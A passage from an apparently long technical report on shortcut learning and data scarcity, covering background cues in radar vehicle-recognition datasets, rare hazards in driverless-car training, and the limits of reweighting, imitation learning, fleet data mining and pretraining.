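Collecting data in more sessions doesn't remove a misleading cue whose cause persists across sessions. Cows usually stand on grass, so most new photographs of cows will also show grass, and a network can still rely on the grass to recognize the cows. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that adding data rarely gets rid of such shortcuts.

### Why a matching test set misses the problem

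Engineers often create a test set by setting aside a random part of their collection, so the test set contains the same accidental cues as the training set. A test set for the stars and moons would have stars in the same two corners, and a network that looked only at position would get a perfect score. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2022) defines a shortcut solution as one that has a low loss on data like the training data, but a much higher loss than the intended solution on data from elsewhere. It lists examples from image recognition and from imitation learning, in which a system learns by copying human behaviour.

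A matching test can even favour the worse classifier. Take the averaging classifier from the worked example, where the classes centre on **u** and −**u** and *a* = |**u**|/*s*. Suppose the background adds a second signal **v**, at right angles to **u**, with strength *b* = |**v**|/*s*. With unlimited training data from one place, the average is **u** + **v**, and the error in that place is

Φ(−√(*a*² + *b*²))

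In a new place, where the background has nothing to do with the class, **v** contributes only noise and the error is

Φ(−*a*² / √(*a*² + *b*²))

If *a* and *b* are both 2, the classifier that uses the background has an error of 0.2% in the original place and 7.9% in the new one. A classifier that ignored the background would have an error of 2.3% in both. An engineer who compared the two on a test set from the original place would choose the one that uses the background, which makes more than three times as many errors in the new place. If the backgrounds in the new place were swapped between the classes, its error would be 50%.

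### Early warnings about MSTAR

Radar researchers have known for two decades that MSTAR has this problem. Shaya traces the warning to Schumacher and Rosenbach (2004) and Schumacher and Schiller (2005). They found that several recognition methods scored well by exploiting clutter that the training and test images shared, and they warned against extrapolating MSTAR results to real conditions. These methods came before deep learning, so the problem is older than modern networks.

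Shaya also cites Belloni and colleagues, who blanked out the clutter in a trained network's test images. Accuracy fell from 98% to 33%, almost as low as the 27% with the vehicle blanked out instead. Some of that drop may have come from the blanking itself, because the network had never seen images with large empty areas.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, estimated how much each part of an image contributes to a network's decision. They divided each MSTAR image into vehicle, shadow and clutter, and replaced every combination of these regions with faint noise. They then calculated each region's Shapley value, a measure from game theory. Here it is the average change in the network's score for the correct class when that region is restored, across all possible orders of restoring the three regions. Clutter's share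 ranged from 27% to 50% across eight networks, and the network with the 50% share also had the highest test accuracy, 98.2%.

Brightness partly explained the networks' reliance on clutter. Each class had a typical ratio of vehicle brightness to clutter brightness, and these ratios were similar in the training and test sets. When Li and colleagues rescaled the clutter so that the ratio varied randomly within the same three-decibel range for every class, clutter's share of the influence on the networks' decisions fell. The larger networks still relied on the clutter's texture. Even on flat grassland, the height, density and water content of the grass affect the radar echo.

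### Removing the vehicle from the image

ATRNet-STAR, with its five scenes, was supposed to be a harder and more realistic test than MSTAR. Shaya checked whether it had the same flaw, using ConvNeXt-Small, a modern image network that had already been trained on photographs. The study compared four inputs:

- the full image;
- the background only, with a square around the vehicle set to zero;
- the vehicle only, with everything outside the square set to zero;
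- the mask position only, a map of which pixels were blank, with no radar data at all.

The square was the same size for every vehicle in a dataset, so it could not reveal the vehicle's size. ATRNet-STAR's vehicles are off-centre, however, so their positions might indicate their type, and the mask-position input tests for this. Shaya trained a separate network on each input and tested it with the same masking, so that blank areas would not be unfamiliar to the network. Each result is the average of three runs with different random seeds, and results varied little between runs.

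| Test images | Full image | Background only | Vehicle only | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR, standard test | 99.1% | 73.3% | 98.5% | 10% |
| ATRNet-STAR, random split | 90.8% | 63.3% | 87.3% | 2.5% |
| ATRNet-STAR, training scenes | 96.8% | 75.6% | 94.7% | 2.5% |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | 22.8% | 6.9% | 30.8% | 2.5% |

The 73.3% accuracy on MSTAR is striking because the blank square covered the central 96 by 96 pixels of a 128-pixel image, leaving only a frame of grass 16 pixels wide. Accuracy was only slightly higher, at 74.9%, with a 64-pixel square, so the useful information was not just in the ground next to the vehicle. A small network trained from scratch also reached 61.8% with the larger square, compared with 80.6% on full images.

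On ATRNet-STAR's random split, the background alone gave 63.3% accuracy, or 25 times chance. The mask position alone gave 5.2%, so it explains very little of the background result. Accuracy on full images was 90.8%, lower than the 96.0% that the dataset's creators report for a similar network, because Shaya limited the training data to 800 images per vehicle type.

The background can give away the vehicle even in a dataset with only five scenes, because the same vehicle often stayed on the same patch of ground from one image to the next. *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that a drone carried the radar around each scene and that the team seldom moved the vehicles because of the time and cost. The radar also recorded four polarizations, producing four images of the same vehicle on the same ground, with the radio waves sent and received in different orientations. The random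 70/30 split scatters these images between the training and test sets. For any test image, the chance that at least one of the other three is in the training set is 1 − 0.3³, or 97%. Nearly every test image therefore shows a patch of ground that the network has already seen with the same vehicle on it.

Shadows may account for some of the 63.3%. When the radar points only 15 degrees below the horizontal, a truck three metres tall casts a shadow about 11 metres long. If each pixel is about as wide as the radar's resolution of 12 to 15 centimetres, the edge of the blank square is only five or six metres from the vehicle's centre, so part of the shadow would remain visible. But vehicles cast shadows in new scenes too, so a network that relied mainly on shadows should still have worked there. The background-only network did very badly in new scenes, which suggests that most of what it had learned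 was specific to the old ones.

These controls measure how much a network could learn from the background, but they do not directly measure how much it uses the background when it can also see the vehicle, which alone was enough to score 98.5% on MSTAR. The tests on new scenes are better evidence of what the full-image network relied on.

### A change of scene

In ATRNet-STAR's official test of this problem, networks train on images from two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil, and are tested on images from a city, a factory and a wood. Shaya's network was 96.8% accurate in the training scenes but 22.8% accurate in the new ones. Showing the network only the vehicle raised accuracy in the new scenes to 30.8%, with gains in all three. So the unfamiliar background was itself causing some of the errors, as in the algebra above.

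Eight points is a small part of a 74-point fall. The 96.8% is slightly inflated because Shaya used the same validation images to decide when to stop training, but that cannot explain the gap. Liu and colleagues point to changes in how the vehicles themselves appear. Buildings and roadside trees hide some of them from the radar, and nearby trees add echoes on top of others. The vehicle-only images also contained background. The median vehicle fits in a box 45 pixels wide, so more than two-thirds of the 80-pixel square was its surroundings. A tighter outline might have helped more.

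Pulella, Sica and colleagues (2024) found a similar result in *Generalization in deep learning-based aircraft classification for SAR imagery*, using 60 satellite radar images of five airports. When training and test images came from all five, a small network recognized one type of aircraft with an average accuracy of 98%, counting aircraft and non-aircraft equally. Its accuracy fell to 72% on an airport missing from its training set. A larger network's accuracy fell only from 99% to 93%, so the loss depends on the network as well as the data.

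Parked aircraft often stay in the same place or return to it, so a network can learn to associate an aircraft type with a parking spot. Pulella and colleagues consider this a likely shortcut, but they could not separate its effect from that of differences in how the satellites had imaged each airport. In another test, they held back the winter images of a single airport, and average accuracy on those images was only 70 to 75%. Snow around the aircraft can appear as bright as the fuselage in radar images.

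### Does training on more radar images help?

ConvNeXt was trained on photographs before any radar images, so a network trained on more radar data might rely more on the vehicle. *SARATR-X* (2024) introduced a foundation model for radar recognition, meaning a large model that engineers can adapt to many tasks. The model trained first on photographs and then on about 180,000 radar images. In both stages it learned without labels, by filling in hidden parts of each image.

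Shaya adapted this model to MSTAR and ATRNet-STAR and repeated the controls. On full images it was about as accurate as ConvNeXt, with 99.1% on MSTAR and 91.3% on ATRNet-STAR's random split. With the vehicle removed, it was more accurate than ConvNeXt in every run, reaching 79.2% on MSTAR and 67.5% on ATRNet-STAR. This shows that the model is better than ConvNeXt at extracting information from the background when the vehicle is missing. Shaya takes it as a sign that the model also relies more on the background in full images, which this test does not establish.

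The radar model also did poorly in new scenes. Its accuracy was 16.8% on full images and 26.1% with only the vehicle visible, so the background misled it too. ConvNeXt did better on both, but in the tests by Liu and colleagues the radar model was ahead, with 19.5% against 16.5%. The ranking means little, because small differences in training can evidently reverse it.

Shaya suggests that training a model to fill in missing parts of radar images teaches it to represent terrain texture well, which helps within one collection but fails outside it. This explanation is plausible but untested. The study tested only one radar foundation model, with one training recipe, and had to enlarge the images to fit the model.

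### Gaps in the viewing angle

A dataset can also be too narrow in the angles it covers. The depression angle is how far below the horizontal the radar points, and it changes both the vehicle's shadow and which parts of the vehicle reflect most strongly. ATRNet-STAR has images at 15, 30, 45 and 60 degrees. Shaya trained networks on all 14 combinations that left out at least one of these angles, then tested each network on the angles left out of its training data. Every combination had 230 images per vehicle type, divided equally among its angles.

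Accuracy averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees from the test angle, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. With the total number of training images fixed, adding more angles did not help. At a gap of 15 degrees, networks trained on one, two and three angles averaged 58%, 58% and 56%. Adding a distant angle could lower accuracy, because it left fewer images for a nearer, more useful one. For a test at 45 degrees, training at 30 degrees alone gave 71%, while splitting the images between 15 and 30 degrees gave 64%.

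Scores varied a lot around these averages. A network trained at 45 degrees scored 72% at 30 degrees but only 42% at 60 degrees, although both are 15 degrees from the training angle. The experiment also used few images, and Shaya notes that training on more angles might help if each had plenty of data.

A military library of reference images will probably cover most vehicles from most angles, with a few gaps. To imitate this, Shaya trained networks on 30 vehicle types at two angles and on another ten at only the first. Shaya rotated the types so that each of the 40 lacked second-angle training images once. The table shows accuracy at the second angle for the types that lacked those images.

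| Training angle → test angle | No type has images at the test angle | The other 30 types have them |
|---|---|---|
| 30° → 45° | 71.0% | 68.6% |
| 15° → 45° | 41.0% | 28.7% |
| 15° → 60° | 22.4% | 9.0% |

Adding training images from the second angle for 30 of the 40 vehicle types made the other 10 harder to recognize. At the largest gap, the network assigned 89.5% of the images of those 10 types to one of the 30, whereas random guessing among all 40 would have given 75%. Shaya attributes this to another shortcut. Every training image from the second angle showed one of the 30 types, so the network learned to treat the look of that angle as evidence for them.

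This failure would be hard to notice in use. The network would seem competent at the second angle because it recognized the 30 well-covered types there with 69 to 86% accuracy, but when shown a missing vehicle, it would name a different one. The US Air Force had trouble with an unfamiliar viewing angle in a prototype targeting system. Since operators normally know their radar's angle, Shaya proposes checking how far it is from that of the nearest library image of each candidate vehicle, and passing the new image to a human analyst if the gap is large. Simulated radar images could supply some of the missing views, but they differ from measured ones and would need controls of their own.

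The study has other limits. It used only the brightness of the radar echo, not its phase, and most of the results come from one type of network. The angles were 15 degrees apart, so the study could not measure the effect of smaller gaps. The library experiment covered just three pairs of angles.

### What the remedies can remove

The simplest remedy is to crop the image to the vehicle. *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* (2023) found that networks trained on the vehicle alone did significantly better on MSTAR than networks trained on whole images. Shaya saw no such gain on MSTAR (98.5% with cropping, 99.1% without), and cropping helped only when the scene changed. Cropping also requires the system to find the vehicle first, and a mistake in that search would carry over into the crop. As Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Fifty Years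 of SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, the classic systems searched a large image for possible targets, rejected the false alarms, and only then identified what was left.

A close outline removes more background than a square, but someone usually has to draw outlines for the training images. *Learning Object-Centric Representations in SAR Images with Multi-Level Feature Fusion* (Jang, Cho and Kim, 2025) describes a system, built on the radar foundation model, that learns to separate vehicles from clutter without drawn outlines. On ATRNet-STAR's random split, its outlines scored 44% on a scale where 0 is chance and 100% is perfect agreement with the true outlines. The best earlier method scored 37%. At 44%, the outlines still include a lot of background or miss a lot of the vehicle. Even a perfect outline would not remove a tree's echo where it overlaps a truck, or show the truck from a new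 angle.

Another approach is to paste each vehicle onto many different backgrounds during training, so that the background no longer predicts the type. Shaya cites Geng and colleagues, who trained networks this way and reported that swapping the clutter in MSTAR's test images cuts accuracy to between 50 and 60%. But the new backgrounds must be varied, and a pasted vehicle lacks the shadows and echoes that real surroundings would give it. The network may also learn to rely on the edges of the pasted patch as a new shortcut.

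Engineers can also add an invariance penalty to the loss, which grows when a new background alters the network's internal description of the vehicle. This discourages the network from using the background, even where doing so would help on the training set. *Hierarchical Disentanglement-Alignment Network for Robust SAR Vehicle Recognition* (2023) combines this penalty with generated training images and a mask that separates the vehicle from clutter. Its network had the best scene-change score of the ten that Liu and colleagues tested, but only 33.6%. Shaya's plain crop came within three percentage points of that score, although the two used different networks and training recipes.

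The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), which works on detecting nuclear activity, tried something similar on signals from an instrument. Its researchers ran the instrument in an isolated setting, in the laboratory next door and in an adjacent building, where the background kept changing. According to PNNL's *Sidestepping the Thin Data Problem in National Security* (2021), they used the timing and consistency of patterns over a week of experiments to separate those that indicated only the instrument from those that also indicated the background. They then trained a network to ignore the second group. It did worse on the training data, but over multiple runs on real data it made about 25% fewer errors than a conventional system. The article does not give the error rates, so it is hard to know how useful the improvement was.

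PNNL's method worked because the background changed while the instrument stayed the same. Background swapping and invariance penalties need the same kind of variation, or someone to mark the vehicle's pixels. If a team has photographed each vehicle type in only one place, and nobody has marked the vehicles, an algorithm cannot use the data to separate the vehicle from the place.

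## Why do dangerous events stay rare in large datasets, and what does that do to learned decisions?

Driverless-car fleets record the same kinds of vehicle and pedestrian against thousands of backgrounds, so models trained on their data avoid some of the shortcuts that cause errors in radar recognition. But the fleets record very few dangerous events. Doubling a fleet's mileage roughly doubles both the near-crashes and the uneventful driving in its data, so the share of dangerous events stays about the same.

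Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, call this problem the curse of rarity. Safety-critical events are so improbable, and driving varies in so many ways at once, that most of the data contain almost no information about these events. Engineers more often speak of the "long tail", meaning a huge number of situations that are each very unlikely. Liu and Feng think the low probabilities matter more than the shape of the distribution. The problem gets worse as cars get safer, because they have fewer dangerous events to learn from.

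### Estimating a small probability

Suppose a hazard has probability *p* in each scene, and an engineer has *n* independent scenes. The expected number of hazards is *np*, and its standard deviation is about √(*np*) when *p* is small. Dividing one by the other gives

relative error ≈ 1 / √(*np*)

If a hazard occurs in one scene in 100,000, a million scenes will contain about ten examples, and the estimate of its frequency will typically be off by about 32%. Reducing that error to 10% takes about 100 examples, or ten million scenes. Measuring how often a detector misses the hazard takes even more data. If the detector misses 1% of examples, an engineer needs about a billion scenes to see 100 misses.

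The formula uses the number of independent events, so extra frames of the same event add little. *Safety-Critical Learning for Long-Tail Events* (Zimmer et al., 2025) presents a public dataset of real crashes on a German motorway, recorded with four roadside cameras and laser scanners. The dataset has 48,144 labelled frames but only ten crashes. If every pair of frames from the same crash had a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size would be about 20.

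### How ordinary driving hides the signal

Rarity also slows training. Each training step averages the pushes that individual examples give to the network's parameters. Take one direction in which the network must move to handle the hazard. Suppose that hazardous scenes push it that way by *g* on average, that ordinary scenes push it neither way on average, and that individual pushes of both kinds scatter with standard deviation τ. The ratio of signal to noise in the average push is then

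- using all *n* scenes: (*g*/τ) · *p*√*n*
- using only the hazards among them: (*g*/τ) · √(*np*)

If *g* equals τ and there is one hazard per 100,000 scenes, estimating the push to within 10% would take a trillion scenes. Using only the hazards would reduce that to ten million scenes, which contain 100 hazards. Liu and Feng prove more generally that, under similar conditions, leaving out the ordinary data keeps the expected gradient the same and cuts its variance by a factor of at least 1/*p*, or a million for a one-in-a-million event.

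They add that the conditions need not hold exactly, but in supervised learning the two tend to hold at different times. Early in training, the gradients from all scenes may be about equally noisy, but the network still has a lot to learn from ordinary scenes. Later it has little left to learn from them, but their gradients also shrink because it already predicts them well. The noise stays large only where ordinary driving is unpredictable, for example in whether a driver overtakes a slow truck or waits behind it.

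Engineers must also decide which data to keep. In an earlier preprint, *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022), Liu and Feng warn against keeping only crashes, because a network also needs near misses to learn which actions prevent crashes. Much of a crash recording may be uninformative too, since the danger often appears only in the last few seconds. A car still has to learn ordinary driving, so the data must include that as well.

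### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a detector catches 99% of hazards and wrongly flags only 0.1% of other scenes. With one hazard per 100,000 scenes, ten million scenes would give these results:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 hazards | 99 | 1 |
| 9,999,900 other scenes | about 10,000 | about 9,989,900 |

Only 99 of about 10,100 alarms are real, so the precision is about 1%. Precision would barely improve if the detector caught every hazard. For half the alarms to be real, the detector would have to flag hazard-free scenes 100 times less often, or about once in 100,000. A car that braked hard at every alarm would do so unnecessarily about 99 times out of 100, but ignoring the alarms would lead to collisions.

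One remedy is to require repeated detections. Zimmer and colleagues count a crash only when their trained detector finds it in at least three consecutive frames. If errors in successive frames were independent, a 0.1% false-alarm rate would fall to one in a billion, and the detector would still catch 97% of hazards. But errors in neighbouring frames tend to occur together, so the actual reduction in false alarms is smaller.

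The team also analysed 128 days of motorway recordings automatically and identified 120 breakdowns among 831,969 vehicles. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% per vehicle would have produced over 800 false breakdowns, so the software's rate must have been lower. How much lower is unclear, because the paper gives the crash detector's speed but not its accuracy.

### Giving rare examples more weight

The usual response to class imbalance is reweighting, which multiplies the loss on each rare example so that the class as a whole counts for more. This can reduce the noise from ordinary scenes. In the calculation above, raising the weight on hazards moves the signal-to-noise ratio from the first formula towards the second, but it cannot go beyond the second because the number of hazards is still *np*.

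If ten hazards in a million scenes receive half the total weight, any average over the weighted data is about as uncertain as an average over 40 equally weighted scenes. A large network can also memorize the ten hazards. Reweighting distorts the network's probabilities too, because the network trains as though half of all scenes were hazardous. An output of 90% would correspond to a real probability of about 0.009%, so engineers have to correct the output before a car acts on it.

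Focal loss, which Lin, Goyal and colleagues introduced in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* (2017), puts the weight on difficult examples instead of rare ones. If the network gives the correct answer a probability *c*, the loss is

−(1 − *c*)^γ · log *c*

where γ is often 2. At *c* = 0.99 the extra factor is 0.0001, so easy examples almost disappear. Take a million scenes with ten hazards, and a network that gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 in ordinary scenes and 0.1 in hazardous ones. The hazards' share of the total loss rises from 0.2% to 95%.

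Mislabelled scenes look difficult too. If 1,000 of the ordinary scenes had wrong labels, and the network gave each wrong label a probability of 0.01, their combined focal loss would be about 240 times that of the ten hazards. Neither method adds information about hazards beyond those ten. Liu and Feng put the limit of existing rebalancing methods at about 1,000 ordinary examples per rare one. Moore and colleagues' sonar patches, at 159 to one, are within that limit, but the ratio in driving often exceeds a million to one.

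### Small errors in copied driving

A steering mistake, unlike a detection mistake, changes what the camera records next. Many driving systems use imitation learning, in which a network learns to predict the human driver's action from the camera image. If the network steers slightly wide, the car reaches a position that careful drivers rarely occupy, so the training data contain few examples of how to get back. The network's next action is then more likely to be wrong too.

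Ross and Bagnell worked out how bad this can get in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010). Suppose the network makes a mistake with probability ε per step in situations that human drivers reach, and that each step spent off course costs at most 1. A first mistake at step *t* of a drive with *T* steps can spoil all the *T* − *t* + 1 steps from there on. Adding these up gives ε*T*(*T* + 1)/2, so

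extra cost ≤ ε*T*²

In ordinary supervised learning, the total error would grow only in proportion to *T*. A car that makes ten decisions a second, with one mistake per 1,000 decisions, makes 300 decisions in 30 seconds. It would spend an average of 0.3 of those 300 steps off course if it recovered at once, and about 41 if it never recovered. Over a minute, the averages would be 0.6 and 149. Real cars fall somewhere between these extremes, since many small steering errors are easy to correct.

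The remedy is to collect examples of recovery. In DAgger, a method Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed in 2011, the network drives, an expert labels each situation it reaches with the right action, and engineers add these examples to the training set and retrain the network. After enough rounds, the extra cost is at most about *u*ε*T*, where ε is now the error rate on the situations the network reaches and *u* is the most that one mistake can add to the cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If a good driver could always recover within a few steps, the extra cost again grows in proportion to *T*. If the mistake is itself a crash, *u* is as large as before and corrective data does not help.

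Letting a partly trained network drive on public roads is dangerous, so developers use simulators, safety drivers or special camera setups. For *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2016), Bojarski and colleagues at Nvidia mounted extra cameras to the left and right of the centre one. Each side camera showed the road as it would look from an off-centre car, and the team labelled those images with steering that would bring the car back to the centre.

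Even very large imitation datasets consist mostly of routine actions. In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025) trained a network on up to 8,192 hours of driving from more than ten countries. Lane keeping made up 91.8% of the data, turns 5.2% and lane changes 3%. They left the car's past path out of the input because it predicts the next few seconds so well that the network might have ignored the camera. They ran open-loop tests, which compare the network's planned path with the human's at each moment of a recording, so errors cannot build up. They also ran closed-loop tests, in which the network drives a simulated car and its mistakes affect the situations it faces next.

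### Learning from fixed logs

A system that copies people cannot easily learn to outperform them. Reinforcement learning might, because it learns from rewards and penalties, such as a penalty for a collision. The usual methods estimate each action's value, the total reward expected after taking it, and choose the action with the highest estimate. In most applications the system learns by trial and error, which is unacceptable on public roads. Researchers have therefore developed offline reinforcement learning, which uses only existing logs.

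Actions that drivers rarely took are a problem for these methods. Suppose a car comes up behind a stopped truck. The logs contain 10,000 cases of braking, which has a true value of 1, and four cases each of ten unusual manoeuvres, such as swerving onto the shoulder, which all have a true value of 0. If individual outcomes have a standard deviation of 2, the estimate for braking will be very close to 1, but the estimate for each unusual manoeuvre will have a standard error of 1. Each then has a 16% chance of looking better than braking, and there is an 82% chance that at least one of the ten will.

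For actions that appear nowhere in the logs, the network extrapolates a value. A system that could experiment would try the swerve, get a poor result and lower its estimate, but a system that has only logs can't make this correction. The error also spreads to earlier actions, because these methods calculate the value of each action from the best value available after it.

Pessimistic methods subtract a penalty that grows with uncertainty. In the example, subtracting two standard errors from every estimate cuts the chance of choosing an unusual manoeuvre from 82% to about 1.5%. Uncertainty is hard to measure in a large network, so conservative Q-learning (Kumar et al., 2020) instead adds a term to the loss that lowers the values of actions in general and raises those of the actions in the logs.

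However, a pessimistic system penalises rare actions whether they are good or bad. If swerving is the only way to avoid a child, the system may still brake and hit the child, even if the logs contain four successful swerves. Emergency manoeuvres are rare in logs because emergencies are rare, so this is a serious limitation for safety.

### Sparse and noisy rewards

Rewards can be as scarce as hazards. If a car is penalized only for crashing, and it crashes on one trip in a million, 100,000 trips have a 90% chance of containing no crash. Without a crash, every trip earns the same reward, and the system has no basis for preferring one decision to another. Developers can add penalties for more frequent events, such as following too closely or braking hard. These penalties provide more feedback but may encourage the wrong behavior, since a car that avoids hard braking too strictly will sometimes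 fail to stop.

A person or a model also has to judge the driving. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a set of models called the Critic, which analyses the car's behaviour and produces training signals for other models. As with wrong labels, random errors in these judgements average out only over many trips, and a rare situation may occur in too few. Because dangerous events are rare, a critic with the same error rates as the detector above would give 99% of its penalties to harmless driving.

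### Will enough miles cover the long tail?

One view is that a big enough fleet will record nearly everything that matters, especially if engineers search its data for rare cases. In January 2026, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that safe unsupervised driving would need roughly 10 billion miles of training data, according to CleanTechnica's *Does Tesla Need Another Year of Self-Driving Training?* (2026). Tesla passed that total within months. Carscoops reported that the fleet was then adding about 29 million miles a day, but that an unsupervised version for customers still seemed far off.

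By December, Tesla was running robotaxis in several cities, including some cars without a steering wheel or pedals, and reported that its robotaxis had driven over 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari (2026) notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that this total may include supervised miles. Waymo led the US in paid driverless rides, although its total of more than 200 million driverless miles was only about a fiftieth of Tesla's supervised total. Raw mileage is therefore a poor predictor of progress, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of data because Waymo's cars also use laser scanners, radar and detailed maps.

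Controlled studies, several of which *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) summarizes, find steady gains from more driving data. Some found a power law, in which each doubling of the data cuts the error by the same percentage. Naumann and colleagues found roughly log-linear gains, in which each doubling adds about the same improvement, in both open-loop and closed-loop tests. Their datasets ranged from 16 to 8,192 hours, a span of nine doublings, and nine more would require about 4.2 million hours. The studies also report average scores over mostly routine driving, so they are weak evidence about rare events.

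*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Zheng and colleagues in which adding rare scenarios to the training data improved driving more than adding randomly chosen ones. This result and the variance calculation above both support targeted mining.

### How Mobileye mines its fleet

Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, has some of the most driving data to search. By 2022 it could search 200 petabytes using descriptions in ordinary language. In *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026), the company says that more than 8 million vehicles now upload data every day and describes Meteor, a tool that automates the search.

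*Driving The Long Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) describes how Meteor uses a driving system's errors to find clips for training. A vision-language model, which handles both images and text, first writes a description of every clip and scores it for properties such as rarity and visibility. When the driving system makes an error, Meteor proposes a cause. In one example, the system seemed to give too little weight to people whose legs or heads were hidden, so Meteor searched for clips matching phrases such as "torso visible, no legs" and "feet hidden by car hood". If the system does significantly worse than average on the retrieved clips, Meteor accepts the explanation and sends the clips for training. When real clips run out, Mobileye generates artificial ones.

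Ordinary training minimizes the average loss, so a situation with probability *p* contributes at most in proportion to *p*, even if the system fails in it every time. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give the example of a motorcyclist lying in the road. An older method called boosting concentrates on the examples with the highest loss, but these may just have wrong labels, as with focal loss. Meteor instead looks for the worst scenario, averaged over many variations:

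minimize over networks, maximize over scenarios *s*: average loss on variations of *s*

A single wrong label has little effect on such an average. But the vision-language model must be able to describe the scenario, and something must first reveal the failure. Tesla has proposed a different way to find candidates, shadow mode, which compares what the software would have done with what the human driver did. Liu and Feng point out that Tesla has published no details. Mobileye has explained its method more fully but has not published figures for how much Meteor reduces errors.

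### The case that returns diminish

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, who run Mobileye, argue that collecting more data alone will be far too slow. In *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* (2026), they analyse a small network for which 90% of training examples are ordinary scenes with two equally good answers. Each label gives one of the two at random, so these scenes keep changing the network's weights even after it has learned them. After *T* examples, the signal from a rare situation with probability *p* is proportional to *pT*, while the noise grows as √(*T*/*d*) in *d* dimensions. The data needed to learn the rare situation therefore grows as 1/*p*², as in the gradient calculation above.

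To get an overall rate of improvement, they assume that the *r*-th most common rare situation has a probability proportional to *r*^−β. A smaller β means a heavier tail. If ordinary scenes added no noise, the network would need to see each rare situation only a few times, so the data needed would grow as 1/*p* instead. The table compares the two cases.

| Tail | Data needed for 100 times fewer errors, with ambiguous ordinary scenes | Without that noise |
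|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 10⁸ times as much | 10⁴ times as much |
| β = 1.25 | 10²⁰ times as much | 10¹⁰ times as much |

Removing the noise helps a great deal, but a heavy tail alone can still make brute-force data collection hopeless. The shape of the distribution affects the total error, even if only *p* matters for any single hazard.

Mobileye's figures are less reliable for describing real systems. To support the heavier tail, the two researchers cite the Chinchilla scaling law as showing that error in large language models falls with an exponent below 0.1. But Hoffmann and colleagues, who published that law in 2022, estimated an exponent of about 0.28 for data, applied to the loss above a floor. At that rate, cutting that part of the loss a hundredfold would take about 14 million times as much data, which is impractical but far less than 10²⁰. Mobileye's model also assigns the right answers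 for rare situations at random, so learning one doesn't help with another. The result would not apply to a network that could generalize between them.

### Reasoning about new situations

People evidently generalize from little driving practice. Liu and Feng note that human drivers typically train for less than 100 hours, though a learner driver has also spent years watching people, animals and falling objects. Some developers hope to get such knowledge from vision-language models, which are trained on far more than driving data. In a January 2026 article, Stuff cites Nvidia's Alpamayo, which writes out its reasoning, as part of this trend.

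The argument for reasoning is strongest where familiar things appear in unfamiliar combinations. Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, gives an example in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*. A car should stop at a fixed stop sign and then go, even if a pedestrian is resting a hand on the pole. If a construction worker is holding the sign, the car should stay stopped until the worker turns it round. Twenty such yes-or-no details can combine in over a million ways. In *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving*, Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2026) compare a clear lane beside a motorway queue with a similar gap beside a school bus just after classes end. They judge that human drivers are still better at taking such context into account.

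Waymo combines both approaches. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a cycle in which software finds problems in the millions of miles its cars drive each week, labels the relevant data and retrains the models. But the company also says nobody can find every edge case. It uses a vision-language model to give the driving system hints in unfamiliar scenes, such as a police officer directing traffic by hand. That model is too slow to control the car and has weak spatial reasoning, so a faster system does the driving and a separate layer checks every planned path. Srikanth Thirumalai, a Waymo vice president, told Axios that even the best models still hallucinate (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). Waymo has a commercial interest in this argument, since it favours companies with long experience and expensive sensors.

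Reasoning has not yet been shown to substitute for examples. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, which introduced the KITScenes LongTail set, found a mismatch between what such models write and how they drive. Retraining may not work either. Koopman cites a *Wired* report that a school district tried without success to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. He suspects that bad driving behavior is hard to remove from networks that go directly from sensor data to driving, but calls this speculation.

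Koopman expects robotaxis to depend on human remote assistants for a long time. Remote assistance works only if the car requests it in time, and a network is often overconfident in situations it has not learned. Liu and Feng suggest making dangerous situations less common, for example with defensive driving or roadside sensors that detect objects around corners. A car that slows down beside a stopped school bus has more time to brake for a child, even if its training data contain hardly any examples of children running into the road.

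## How far can pretraining, augmentation and larger models stretch a small dataset?

A team that cannot collect more examples of a rare target can reuse a network trained on other data, learn from unlabelled images, or use the fact that some changes to an image don't change the correct answer. Each method relies on assumptions about how this extra information relates to the target. If an assumption is wrong, the network can do worse than if it had been trained on the small dataset alone.

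### What each method adds and assumes

Transfer learning takes a network pretrained on a large dataset, often ImageNet, and fine-tunes it for a new task. According to Dstl, engineers usually keep the early layers, which pick out general features such as edges and textures, and retrain or replace the last few, which are specific to the old task. They choose how many layers to retrain largely by guesswork. The method assumes that features useful in the old images are also useful in the new ones.

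Self-supervised learning lets a team train a network on unlabelled images. The network might learn to fill in a hidden part of an image, or to produce similar features for two altered copies of the same image. This assumes that the features needed for the artificial task also separate the real classes. Most of a sonar image is seabed, so a network could learn to represent sand well without learning much about mines. SARATR-X, which was trained this way on radar images, also learned to use the background.

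Few-shot learning means learning to recognize new classes from a handful of labelled examples. The usual approach is meta-learning, which trains a network on many small tasks drawn from a larger dataset, each with only a few examples per class. A popular design, the prototypical network, turns each image into a list of numbers, averages the lists for each class, and assigns a new image to the class with the nearest average. The averaging classifier in the worked example is similar, but it lacks the learned features that keep each class compact. Other designs learn starting parameters that can be adapted to a new task in a few training steps.

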